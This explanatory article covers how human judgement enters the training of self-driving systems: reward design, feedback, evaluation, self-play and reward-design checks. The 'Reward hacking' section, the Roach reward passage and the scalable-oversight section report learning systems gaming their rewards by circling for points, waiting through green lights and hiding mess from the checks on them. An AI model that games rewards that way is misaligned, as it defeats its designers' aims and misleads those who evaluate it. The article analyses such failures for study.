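# Human judgement in building self-driving systems: designing rewards, collecting feedback and knowing its limits

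## How a driving system learns and where people come in

A self-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in traffic with little or no help from a human driver. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to repeatedly decide where the vehicle should go next. Some systems use separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, while many newer ones use a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path. With either design, someone has to decide what counts as good driving, because physics and traffic law only partly determine it.

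A car on a two-lane road comes up behind a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The first car can stay behind the bicycle, or it may have room to pass before the oncoming car arrives. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have used similar scenes more than once. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) reduced the choice to overtaking or staying behind, and varied the time left before a collision with oncoming traffic, the time the car had already waited, and whether another vehicle was following. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts on automated vehicles considered a version with an empty opposite lane, a double yellow line that forbids crossing, and a passenger with a meeting to get to. The experts put safety first fairly consistently,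 but they were more flexible about the yellow line, and considerations of efficiency, comfort and public acceptance led them towards different choices. Even a routine driving situation can therefore lack an obviously best action.

### Copying human drivers

Engineers call the part of the system that makes decisions its policy. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the car senses into what it does. The policy often produces a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over a period of time, typically a few seconds. For example, waiting behind the cyclist and passing are two different trajectories. A trajectory can be one the car has already driven or one it has only planned.

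The most direct way to get a policy is imitation learning, which means training it to copy recorded human driving. People drive, the car logs what its sensors picked up and what the driver did, and training adjusts the network until its output resembles the log. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how developers refine driving networks, write the aim as

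minimise (1/N) × Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

Here N is the number of recorded examples, oᵢ is what the car sensed in example i, yᵢ is what the human did next, π is the policy, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the policy's action gets further from the human's.

Imitating human drivers works well where recordings are plentiful, but problems start when the policy drives for itself. Its training covers only the situations that human drivers got into. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in the CARLA driving simulator, describes how the policy's own small errors carry the car into positions that no demonstrator showed it, where the errors can compound. A car slightly off the centre of its lane can drift further and eventually leave the road.

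More varied recordings help with drift, but they help less with showing how the driver's choice compares with the alternatives. Suppose the driver in the log waited behind the cyclist. Training then pulls the policy towards waiting, but the log records only the option the driver took. Passing might have been slightly better, nearly as good, or fatal. The loss is the same in all three cases because it measures only the distance from what the driver did.

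*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how distance from the human's path can be a poor measure of driving quality. In overtaking, a small sideways deviation can take the car out of its lane and into a collision, but the penalty is small because the two paths are so similar. In emergency braking, a plan that stops two metres short of where the human stopped and one that stops two metres beyond both have a squared error of four, but only the second may hit the vehicle in front. Distance can also fail to reflect comfort. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can be equally close to the human's even if one involves hard braking and acceleration for no reason.

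### Rewards and returns

A reward function is meant to fill that gap. It is a formula or model that gives a number to each step of driving, and reinforcement learning uses those numbers to train a policy by trial: the policy drives, usually in simulation, and training strengthens whatever earned more reward. The sum over a whole trajectory is the return. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, for a trajectory τ that passes through states s₁ to s_T by way of actions a₁ to a_(T−1),

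G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)), summed from t = 1 to T − 1

where R is the reward function and G the return. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over the trajectories it would produce. (Many implementations also multiply each later reward by a power of a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more.)

A toy reward with three terms is enough to decide the cyclist scene by arithmetic. Let each step last one second, and let the reward for a step be

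r = metres gained along the route − 500 if the car collides − 5 if it brakes, accelerates or swerves hard

The cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, and the car's desired speed is 10. The results for three ten-second trajectories are below.

| Trajectory | Progress | Collision | Comfort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the cyclist | +50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Pass, with two hard manoeuvres | +100 | 0 | −10 | 90 |
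| Try to pass, hit the oncoming car after four seconds | +40 | −500 | −10 | −470 |

A clean pass scores 40 points more than waiting, but a crash lowers the score by 560 points compared with a clean pass. The expected return of passing is therefore 90 − 560q, where q is the chance of a crash. This equals the return for waiting, 50, when q is 1 in 14. With these weights, a policy that crashed on every fifteenth pass would still outscore a policy that waited. Raising the collision penalty to 50,000 moves the break-even point to about one crash in 1,250 passes, which is still far too dangerous. A person has to choose the penalty, because the mathematics doesn't determine what it should be.

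The toy reward's terms are realistic enough. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms found in driving research into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision, as in the toy reward. The toy reward has no term for traffic rules, so it would not penalise crossing a double yellow line. A reward also needs a progress term. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two training runs with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise; with no incentive to move, the best strategy was often to stay put.

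Adding the terms up is also a choice. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built on recorded driving, combines them in its PDM Score (PDMS), which Shang and colleagues give as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. Because the first two multiply everything else, an at-fault crash brings the score to zero however much progress the car makes. If waiting earns half marks for progress and full marks for everything else, it scores 0.79. A pass with full progress and no marks for comfort scores 0.83 if it leaves a safe margin to the oncoming car, and 0.42 if it does not. The margin therefore determines whether passing ranks above waiting here, but the toy reward does not account for it until the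 cars touch.

Reinforcement learning can build on recordings of human driving. In the Waymo study *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on over 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco and added a simple reward based only on closeness to other vehicles and to the edge of the road. On the most difficult scenes, this cut failures (collisions and departures from the road) by over 38% compared with imitation alone. Training on the reward alone led to swerving and abrupt acceleration.

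Yang and colleagues describe this order, copying first and refining afterwards, for recent systems generally. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a commercial version, in which the company's robotaxi software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

### Testing against a recording and testing in a live scene

Developers score the resulting policy in two ways. The first, open-loop evaluation, compares the policy's plan with a fixed recording. If the recorded driver waited behind the cyclist and the policy plans to pass, the oncoming car still moves as it did in the recording. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. If the measure is distance from the recorded path, the plan to pass scores badly even where passing was safe. *Planning-Oriented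 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists such penalties on valid alternatives among the structural reasons why open-loop scores mislead.

In closed-loop evaluation, the car acts and the scene responds. An oncoming driver may slow down, and an error in the first second changes the situation the policy faces in the third. Some methods fall between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. Lu and colleagues let their own car move freely while the surrounding traffic repeated its logged movements. NAVSIM simulates a single four-second plan in a scene that does not react. Yang and colleagues class this as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based measures.

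Closed-loop tests take hours per model in CARLA, so it matters whether faster open-loop tests predict their results. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for methods with both kinds of score. Across seven methods, distance from the recorded path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, where a perfect predictor would give −1). The method with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. PDMS was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight methods. Eight is a small sample, though, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive scored best on avoiding collisions and came third on PDMS, but only fifth in closed-loop driving. A car that stays behind every cyclist is safe in a four-second clip but makes slow progress over a whole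 route, and Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to penalties for driving too slowly.

### Reward hacking

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour the designer never had in mind. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while defeating the designer's purpose. One careless change to the toy reward would allow it. If the reward counted "metres driven" instead of "metres gained along the route", a car could collect 100 points every ten seconds by making wide, gentle circles in an empty car park at 10 metres per second. It would earn more this way than by waiting for the cyclist or passing, without ever reaching its destination.

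Abouelazm and colleagues warn that progress terms based on speed or distance travelled can reward a car for driving away from its goal. They recommend measuring distance along the route instead. Knox and colleagues use a car driving in circles to illustrate a common loophole, though they found no blatant case in the driving research they reviewed. They suspect that designers who tune rewards by trial and error notice such behaviour and fix it before they publish.

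Outside driving research, systems have actually learned to go in circles to collect reward. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes an experiment by Randlov and Alstrom in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for progress towards a goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The system learned to ride in tiny circles near the start. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program playing a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

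Current driving models show a milder problem with the same cause. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared driving networks before and after reinforcement learning on PDMS. PDMS counts comfort within a single plan but not whether each plan agrees with the one before it, which NAVSIM's second version measures as "extended comfort". Training raised PDMS, but extended comfort fell from above 85 to 27.50 and 21.45 (out of 100) in one family of models, and from 63.69 to 19.67 in another, though a third model lost only 1.85 points. The reward had no term for agreement between successive plans, so it would be a stretch to call this cheating.

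### Where people enter

Human judgement comes into this process at five points.

1. Engineers write the reward, choosing its terms and their weights, and published attempts have often gone wrong.
2. Drivers demonstrate, and their recordings give imitation learning something to copy.
3. Raters score trajectories or pick the better of two, and developers can train a reward model to predict those judgements and use it as the reward function.
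4. People in the car take over when the system errs, which leaves a record of the mistake and of an attempt to correct it; in *Improving While Deployed* (2026), training on refined takeover data raised closed-loop success in five kinds of difficult scenario from 70.87% to 81.60%.
5. Auditors check the automated judges and the finished system, and Waymo, whose AI critic examines millions of road miles a week, still adds expert human judgement to its measurements when it decides what to deploy.

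## Why human judgement is needed and why it is scarce

Having people judge a car's driving costs developers a lot of money. The argument that a car can't learn to drive well without such judgement has four premises.

1. Good driving has many attributes and affects many people, and nothing in the task itself fixes how to weigh them.
2. Part of the standard is tacit, which means that people recognise good driving without being able to write down the rule they use.
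3. Only people can supply the standard, or ratify one that a machine proposes.
4. The attention people can give does not grow with the miles driven.

The first three premises make human judgement necessary, and the fourth makes it scarce. The third is too strong as stated, and some recent policies that learned to drive without human examples seriously challenge the whole argument.

### Many attributes and many stakeholders

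The toy reward for the cyclist scene had three terms. Knox and colleagues list many more things that matter in a drive, including fuel use, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, pollution and the effects on people outside the car. A designer has to measure each one and combine them all into a single number. Many parties also have interests at stake, including passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and residents, and the weight of each interest varies with the place and with who runs the car. An ideal design might therefore need several reward functions.

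Knox and colleagues describe two more difficulties for reward designers. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward serves its stakeholders' interests, and as far as they can tell, designers often judge a reward by watching the policies it produces. Feedback in driving also comes late, because much of a trip's value depends on whether the car arrives. Designers are therefore tempted to reward intermediate behaviour, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, which can speed up learning but also change which policy ranks best.

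Existing benchmarks already weight the elements of good driving differently. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) tested one policy on three benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' definitions of good driving sometimes conflict. CARLA's scoring penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, does not penalise running red lights, rewards progress strongly and takes off marks for hard braking, so running the light can raise the score.

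Premise 1 therefore looks safe, but on its own it requires very little human time. A committee could agree on the weights once and have no further work to do, provided that its formula captured what the members meant.

### Standards that people can apply but not write down

Stop lines show why the committee would have trouble. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line, but they could tell by watching. They reviewed recordings of 117 stop-sign violations reported by CARLA, which had counted them all as the same kind of infraction. In 62% the car had nobody to yield to, in 24% it yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14%, or about 16 cases, it failed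 to stop and created a dangerous situation.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) call comfort "a subjective human feeling" and conclude that its limits also have to come from human data. nuPlan's comfort limit for braking, taken from recorded drivers, is about 4 metres per second squared. CARLA's simulated cars have no human reference, so the team chose a deliberately loose limit of 20, roughly twice the acceleration of gravity. They warn that the result might not be comfortable in a real car.

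The nuPlan limit also shows that engineers can make a tacit standard at least partly explicit by measuring what human drivers do and turning the measurement into a rule. So premise 2 holds for the standard as it is today, but less of the standard remains tacit as engineers find ways to write more of it down.

### Supplying a standard and ratifying one

Premise 3 is false if "supply" means a person must produce every judgement. A collision detector needs no rater, much of traffic law is written down, and Waymo already uses an AI critic to review its fleet's driving.

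Ratifying a standard is harder to hand over to a machine. A machine can apply CARLA's or nuPlan's rule about red lights equally well, but which rule a city should adopt depends on the interests of the people who ride in the cars and walk in front of them. Those people, or someone answerable to them, therefore have to accept the rule. A good enough model might predict what they would accept, but checking its predictions would mean asking people again. The defensible version of premise 3 is therefore that people have to ratify the standard and check from time to time that the machinery still applies it, which could take far less work than rating every drive.

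### Hours, skill and rare scenes

The arithmetic behind premise 4 starts with a million miles at 25 miles per hour. That is 40,000 hours of driving, which would take 1,000 people a 40-hour week to watch. In August 2026 Waymo said it drove "millions" of miles a week on roads and "tens of billions" in simulation. The table uses the lowest reading of each phrase, two million and twenty billion.

| Driving per week | Hours at 25 mph | Full-time viewers needed |
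|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 million road miles | 80,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 billion simulated miles | 800 million | 20 million |

Even if the cars averaged 50 miles per hour and viewers watched at double speed, reviewing the simulated miles would still occupy five million people.

People can quickly estimate how often a car brakes too hard from a random sample of its driving, without watching all of it. Sampling works much less well for rare mistakes. If a policy makes a serious error once in a million miles, a team of 25 people watching for a week would see 25,000 miles and have about a 1 in 40 chance of catching one.

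Rater hours are in short supply, but they are the easiest resource to buy. Skilled raters are also scarce and take longer to find. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by one of their policies and estimated that in 84% of them the light had changed after the car crossed the stop line. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car has not fully entered the intersection, whereas their own simulator penalises only a car that touches the line while the light is red. A viewer who didn't know both definitions would have seen a car running a red light. The team tested rule-following on only one of its two policies because the manual work was so laborious.

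Examples of rare scenes are also scarce, and adding raters doesn't help, because nobody can judge a scene that was never recorded. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a company's account of how it trains autonomous trucks, points out that a person can drive for years without meeting a particular dangerous situation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls many safety-critical interactions "vanishingly rare" in human driving logs. Simulation can produce such scenes in bulk, but skilled people still have to spend hours judging whether they are realistic and what the car should have done, so it matters a lot which scenes they are given to review.

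### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of getting a system to behave well when the true evaluation takes too many resources to run often. The designer can check whether the system did well, for example by asking a person, but only in a few cases, and the system may extrapolate badly from them.

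"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The real measure of its work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the office. That is too slow for training, which relies instead on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on visible dirt may learn to hide a mess under the rug. For a car, the slow evaluation is an experienced person's careful review of the whole drive, and the quick signals are collisions, distance covered and hard braking.

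Amodei and colleagues treat this as a learning problem. The system is judged on every episode but observes its reward on only a small fraction of them. The simplest method ignores the unscored episodes and learns slowly. A better one trains a reward model on the scored episodes and uses its predictions for the rest, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. The learner can also request scores for the episodes it would learn most from. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggest revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple control task. For a million miles of driving, reviewing even 10% would take 4,000 hours. Reviewing one mile in 10,000 would take only four hours, but the system would then have to learn almost entirely from predicted rewards.

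They also note that a learning system may act too often or too fast for a person to check its actions as they happen. Both problems apply to a self-driving car in traffic.

The term has since acquired a second meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions and finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Driving mostly poses the 2016 problem, because a person who watches the recording can usually tell that the car cut off the cyclist, but reviewers' time is limited.

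### Learning to drive without human examples

All this would matter much less if cars could learn to drive well from a short formula and a fast simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple come close to showing that they can. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, trains a policy by self-play, which means the policy learns by driving among copies of itself. One network controls every moving car, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, and the simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once. Each road user gets a random destination and earns reward for reaching it without crashing. The training uses no recordings of human driving and no scripted scenarios.

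A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The reported cost is less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the full run. A person would need about 25,000 hours to watch one million kilometres of driving at 25 miles per hour.

The resulting policy beat specialists on their own benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner, and 92 on a set of long CARLA routes, against 83 for the best earlier system in the same set-up. On 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recorded data it had 187 collisions, and the team judged only five of them avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulated test with every driver set to drive safely, cars averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average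 about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison favours the policy because the simulated cars shared the road only with copies of themselves, rather than with strangers as people do.

CaRL adds a different kind of evidence, that more human guidance in the reward can make driving worse. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simple reward with that of Roach, an earlier system whose reward uses hand-written rules for the right speed, position and direction. Under Roach's reward, a car standing at a red light earns full marks for having the right speed. Some policies learned to wait through the green as well, so as to collect the same marks at the next red. The simple reward for each step is

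r_t = RC_t × (product of all p_t) − T

RC_t is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step t. Each p_t is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward while the car breaks a less serious rule, such as the speed limit. A serious infraction ends the drive, so the car can't earn the rest of the 100 points, and T subtracts one more point for a collision or for running a red light.

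When each training update used a small batch of 256 steps, Roach's reward led to a driving score of 34, compared with 21 for the simple reward. With batches of 1,024 steps, the score with Roach's reward fell to 2, while the score with the simple reward rose to 38. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, and after 300 million steps CaRL scored 64. A rule-based planner with advance knowledge of the test scenarios scored 73. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, the best results among the purely learned planners in the comparison.

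Together, these results rule out the strong claim that capable driving requires a large supply of human demonstrations or ratings. They also cast doubt on the assumption that a more detailed reward is necessarily better.

### The human choices that remain

People still decided many things in both projects, starting with the reward. GIGAFLOW's reward has nine terms, including penalties for reversing, discomfort and crossing a stop line on red. Training draws most of the weights at random from ranges the team chose, which produces both cautious and reckless drivers. Someone then has to pick the weights for the test car. For the 3-million-kilometre run, the team set the collision weight to 3 and the red-light weight to 1. With the extra penalty for speed, a crash at 10 metres per second carries the same penalty as running four red lights.

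CaRL rewards only route completion, but six conditions end the drive and five reduce the reward. One of the five sets the reward to zero while the car is in the opposite lane. In the cyclist scene, if the car spends 60 metres of a one-kilometre route in that lane to pass, it loses at least 6 of the 100 points, whereas it loses none by waiting. The only incentive to pass is that later rewards are discounted. Another condition favours staying near the lane centre, because without it the car's driving looked unnatural to the researchers.

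The number of points lost in a crash also depends on how much of the route is left. With 90% left, a collision loses the car 91 points before discounting, and with 10% left it loses 11. Jaeger and colleagues encountered a version of this problem on nuPlan, where a car can finish its route before the 15-second scene ends and then has no points left to lose. Their policies drove aggressively until the team added a survival bonus, which supplies up to 60 of the 100 points.

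The simulator contains human judgements too. GIGAFLOW's designers capped red lights at ten seconds in training because a policy that discounts later rewards might learn to run longer ones. They had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. They also repeatedly trained policies and watched videos of the crashes to separate software bugs from bad decisions. They call the viewing tools they built for this instrumental to the project's success.

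Sisask and colleagues saw how much such details matter when they tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results. Their simulator drew each stop line across the entering lane only, and in 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed, the policy had swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. Their better policies scored about 30 on CARLA's standard test routes, while GIGAFLOW scored 93. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the team's networks were a tenth of the size and trained on far less driving, but the team traces several of the failures to the reward and the simulator.

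Benchmarks also shape the reward. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced their own penalties with nuPlan's weights and doubled the training data, CaRL's nuPlan scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1. They don't recommend this kind of reward in general, because in preliminary tests it had made driving in CARLA worse. Of nuPlan's measures, the recorded human drivers score lowest on speed-limit compliance, because people often go slightly over the limit on purpose. Whether a policy that never does so drives better than they do is a matter of human judgement, which nuPlan's designers have already made by counting speeding against the driver.

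Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used self-play to train a driving policy with a minimal reward of +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for crashing or leaving the road. A policy trained this way can learn driving conventions that work among copies of itself but not among people. In traffic replayed from human recordings, it caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. They then trained it again with a penalty for straying too far from a small imitation policy fitted to 30 minutes of human driving. At-fault collisions fell to 0.7%, although the car left the road more often (1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%). Using 30 hours of human driving instead of 30 minutes did not further reduce at-fault collisions. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same mismatch by using a large model of human driving to supply part of the reward.

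Half an hour of driving is easy to collect, so for this kind of training the shortage is in evaluation. It gets worse as policies improve, because rarer incidents take more driving to measure. To be 95% confident that a car has fewer than one incident per 3 million kilometres, a developer needs about 9 million kilometres of driving without an incident. GIGAFLOW and CaRL have so far driven only in simulation, and Sisask and colleagues consider their policy's collision rate too high for the streets of Tartu.

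A crash detector could monitor those 9 million kilometres without a person watching, but it would miss much of what people care about. In 71% of test scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the Tartu policy drove across just behind the person, which Sisask and colleagues counted as yielding.

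## Writing a reward by hand and testing it against human judgement

An engineer who writes a reward for driving usually lists some terms, guesses their weights, trains a policy and watches how it drives, then changes a weight and trains again if the driving looks bad. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that need only the reward formula and some arithmetic, and can expose many faults before any training. They tried the checks on 19 papers about reinforcement learning for driving. For ten of these, they reconstructed the full reward, mostly by writing to the researchers who had designed it.

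| Check | What the designer does | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Look for terms that reward a way of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19 papers had such terms |
| 2. Preference order | Compare the returns of two trajectories that people would rank the same way | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | Find the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- to 17-year-old's |
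| 4. Loopholes | Look for bad behaviour that earns more than a corrected version of it | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Compare the terms with a list of everything that matters | All 10 focus papers lacked something |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Look for an outcome that two terms both count | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Ask where the weights came from | All 8 teams that described their process had tuned by trial and error |
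| 8. Incomplete description | Write down the reward, discount factor, end conditions and length of a step | 1 of 10 focus papers gave all four |

The 2023 journal version treats failing any of the first five checks as a fault and failing the last three as a warning. The preprint treated missing attributes as a warning and gave no result for them. The other counts are the same in both versions.

### Rewarding results and rewarding habits

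Reward shaping means giving extra reward for behaviour the designer thinks will help. The rewards in the 13 papers encouraged habits such as staying near the lane centre, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles and steering straight. Most of these habits are usually good, but one paper's penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

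CIRL, a system that refines an imitation policy with reinforcement learning, uses a reward that can penalize a risky driving habit far more than the crash it might cause. According to the appendix by Knox and colleagues, the reward takes off 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and 100 points for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the opposite lane. One second in that lane therefore loses ten times as many points as a collision, although a collision also ends the drive.

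In the cyclist scene, the car would lose 4,000 points if it spent four seconds in the opposite lane to pass. CIRL's reward gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h at each step, so speeding up from 18 to 36 km/h would add 180 points a second. Even with an empty road ahead, the car would need about 22 seconds at the higher speed to recover the lost points.

Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes and let the policy learn how to achieve them. If designers do want to shape the reward, they should keep the extra terms separate from the true reward and use a method that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Eight of the papers they focused on used shaping, and none followed either recommendation. Two acknowledged the shaping, and only one of those, a study of a racing game, discussed the harm it caused. The car always tried to stay in the middle of the track and so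 missed the best racing line.

The best-known safe method, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, starts by giving every state a number Φ, for example a higher number nearer the destination. The extra reward for a step, without discounting, is

Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over a whole trajectory the intermediate values cancel, which leaves Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever a trajectory ends, all trajectories from the same starting point receive the same total, so their ranking doesn't change. A car that circles near its destination gains nothing by it, because moving away cancels the reward for approaching.

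### A crash against a parked car

People find it hard to give a drive a consistent score, but they can often say easily which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues chose a pair that hardly anyone would dispute. In one trajectory the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers, and in seven the crash scored higher. (One of the seven rewards was for the racing game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply.)

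The paper that introduced the CARLA simulator in 2017 was among the seven. Its reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained. It takes off up to 2 points for straying onto the pavement and up to 2 for straying into the other lane. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, damage runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.00002. The returns for a one-kilometre route are therefore

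- completed drive: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003
- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501
- parked car: 0

One reward function subtracts one fifty-thousandth of a point for wrecking the car. CIRL's penalty is 100 points, but its speed term adds 600 points a second at 60 km/h, so a sixth of a second of driving at that speed offsets the penalty.

Knox and colleagues left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would be unlikely to fix these rewards, because it would shrink the penalty, which comes after the progress, more than the reward for progress.

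The toy reward from the beginning of this reference also fails. On a ten-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 4,500 points (5,000 for progress minus 500 for the crash), while a parked car scores zero.

A reward can fail this check and still train a capable driver. CaRL's simple reward produced good driving in simulation, even though it gives 0 points to a parked car and 49 to a car that crashes halfway along its route (50 for progress, minus 1 for the crash). Completing the route earns 100 points, so a policy that can finish scores higher by doing so. Ranking the crash above staying parked matters when no safe drive is possible, for instance in a snowstorm, or when the policy is still too poor to be on the road.

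### How many kilometres per crash

Two of the nine rewards did rank parking above a drive sure to end in a crash. To test these two, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a crash has to be before parking scores as well as driving. This probability, called the indifference point, shows how much risk the reward tolerates.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes off C points for a crash. A trip is 10 km long, and any crash happens halfway. The returns are 10 for a completed trip, 5 − C for a crash and 0 for parking. If p is the share of trips that the car completes, driving and parking score the same on average when

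10p + (1 − p)(5 − C) = 0

Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (C − 5) / 10

Each completed trip covers 10 km and the crashed trip covers 5, so the distance per crash is

10 × (C − 5) / 10 + 5 = C kilometres

The car earns one point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, so driving and parking score the same if it crashes once every C kilometres, regardless of how long the trips are or where the crashes happen. With a penalty of 100, driving scores better than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 km. At exactly that rate, the car completes 9.5 trips (95 km) for every crash and covers another 5 km on the trip that ends in one. If C is below 5, driving scores better than parking even when the car is certain to crash halfway through a 10 km trip, which is the fault that the previous check detects.

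The toy reward gives 1 point per metre, so with a crash penalty of 500, a car breaks even if it crashes once every 500 metres. Raising the penalty to 50,000 raises the break-even distance to 50 kilometres. To match the American average of one police-reported crash every 829,000 km, a reward that gives 1 point per kilometre would need a penalty of 829,000, while a 10 km trip would earn 10 points.

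LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the stricter of the two remaining rewards. It subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every acceleration, and 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of −31 for a successful trip and −120 for a car that stands still for the full two minutes. At the system's average speed, a crash halfway through the trip gives a return of about −2,342. (Their appendix prints −515.71, which leaves out the speed term, but their final result matches the full formula.) The break-even value of p is 0.9617, or about 25 successful trips per crash. Since a trip is 40 metres long, that is 1.02 km per crash.

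The other reward, for crossing junctions with a restricted view, breaks even at 0.11 km per crash, or about five successful crossings per crash. Distance per crash is a harsh measure for both systems because they drive only where collisions are especially likely. But one crash for every five successful crossings would be intolerable at any junction.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with human crash rates. They took the rate for American drivers aged 16 and 17, the worst age group in their data, and multiplied it by 37, the estimated effect of drunkenness. Even LeTS-Drive's reward would favour driving with a policy that crashed at 2,000 times the resulting rate. The calculation involves many assumptions about speeds and route lengths, but correcting them could hardly close such a large gap.

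A realistic collision penalty could stop the policy from learning. Early in training the car crashes constantly, and if each crash loses 829,000 points, the policy scores best by keeping the car still. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A low penalty can then help early in training while the finished car is still judged by the realistic one.

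### Terms left out or counted twice

The fifth check needs a list of what matters in a drive. Knox and colleagues used eight attributes that they consider part of a good drive, and the rewards in all ten focus papers lacked at least one. Deciding whether a reward lacks an attribute takes judgement, since a penalty for acceleration, for example, partly covers both fuel and comfort. The toy reward leaves out fuel and wear as well as traffic rules, so training on it would not teach a policy to limit fuel use or wear.

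Adding terms to a reward can make it count the same harm twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, a crash that damages the car is penalised for that damage under both. Deleting either term would leave something out, because collisions also hurt people and repair bills also reflect ordinary wear. The designer has to separate injuries, damage to other property and damage to the car, and count each once.

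Even an obvious reward term, such as progress, can be hard to define. Suppose progress is the fraction of the route completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the service that cancels. The value of being dropped off partway depends on what the passenger planned to do, and the car rarely has that information.

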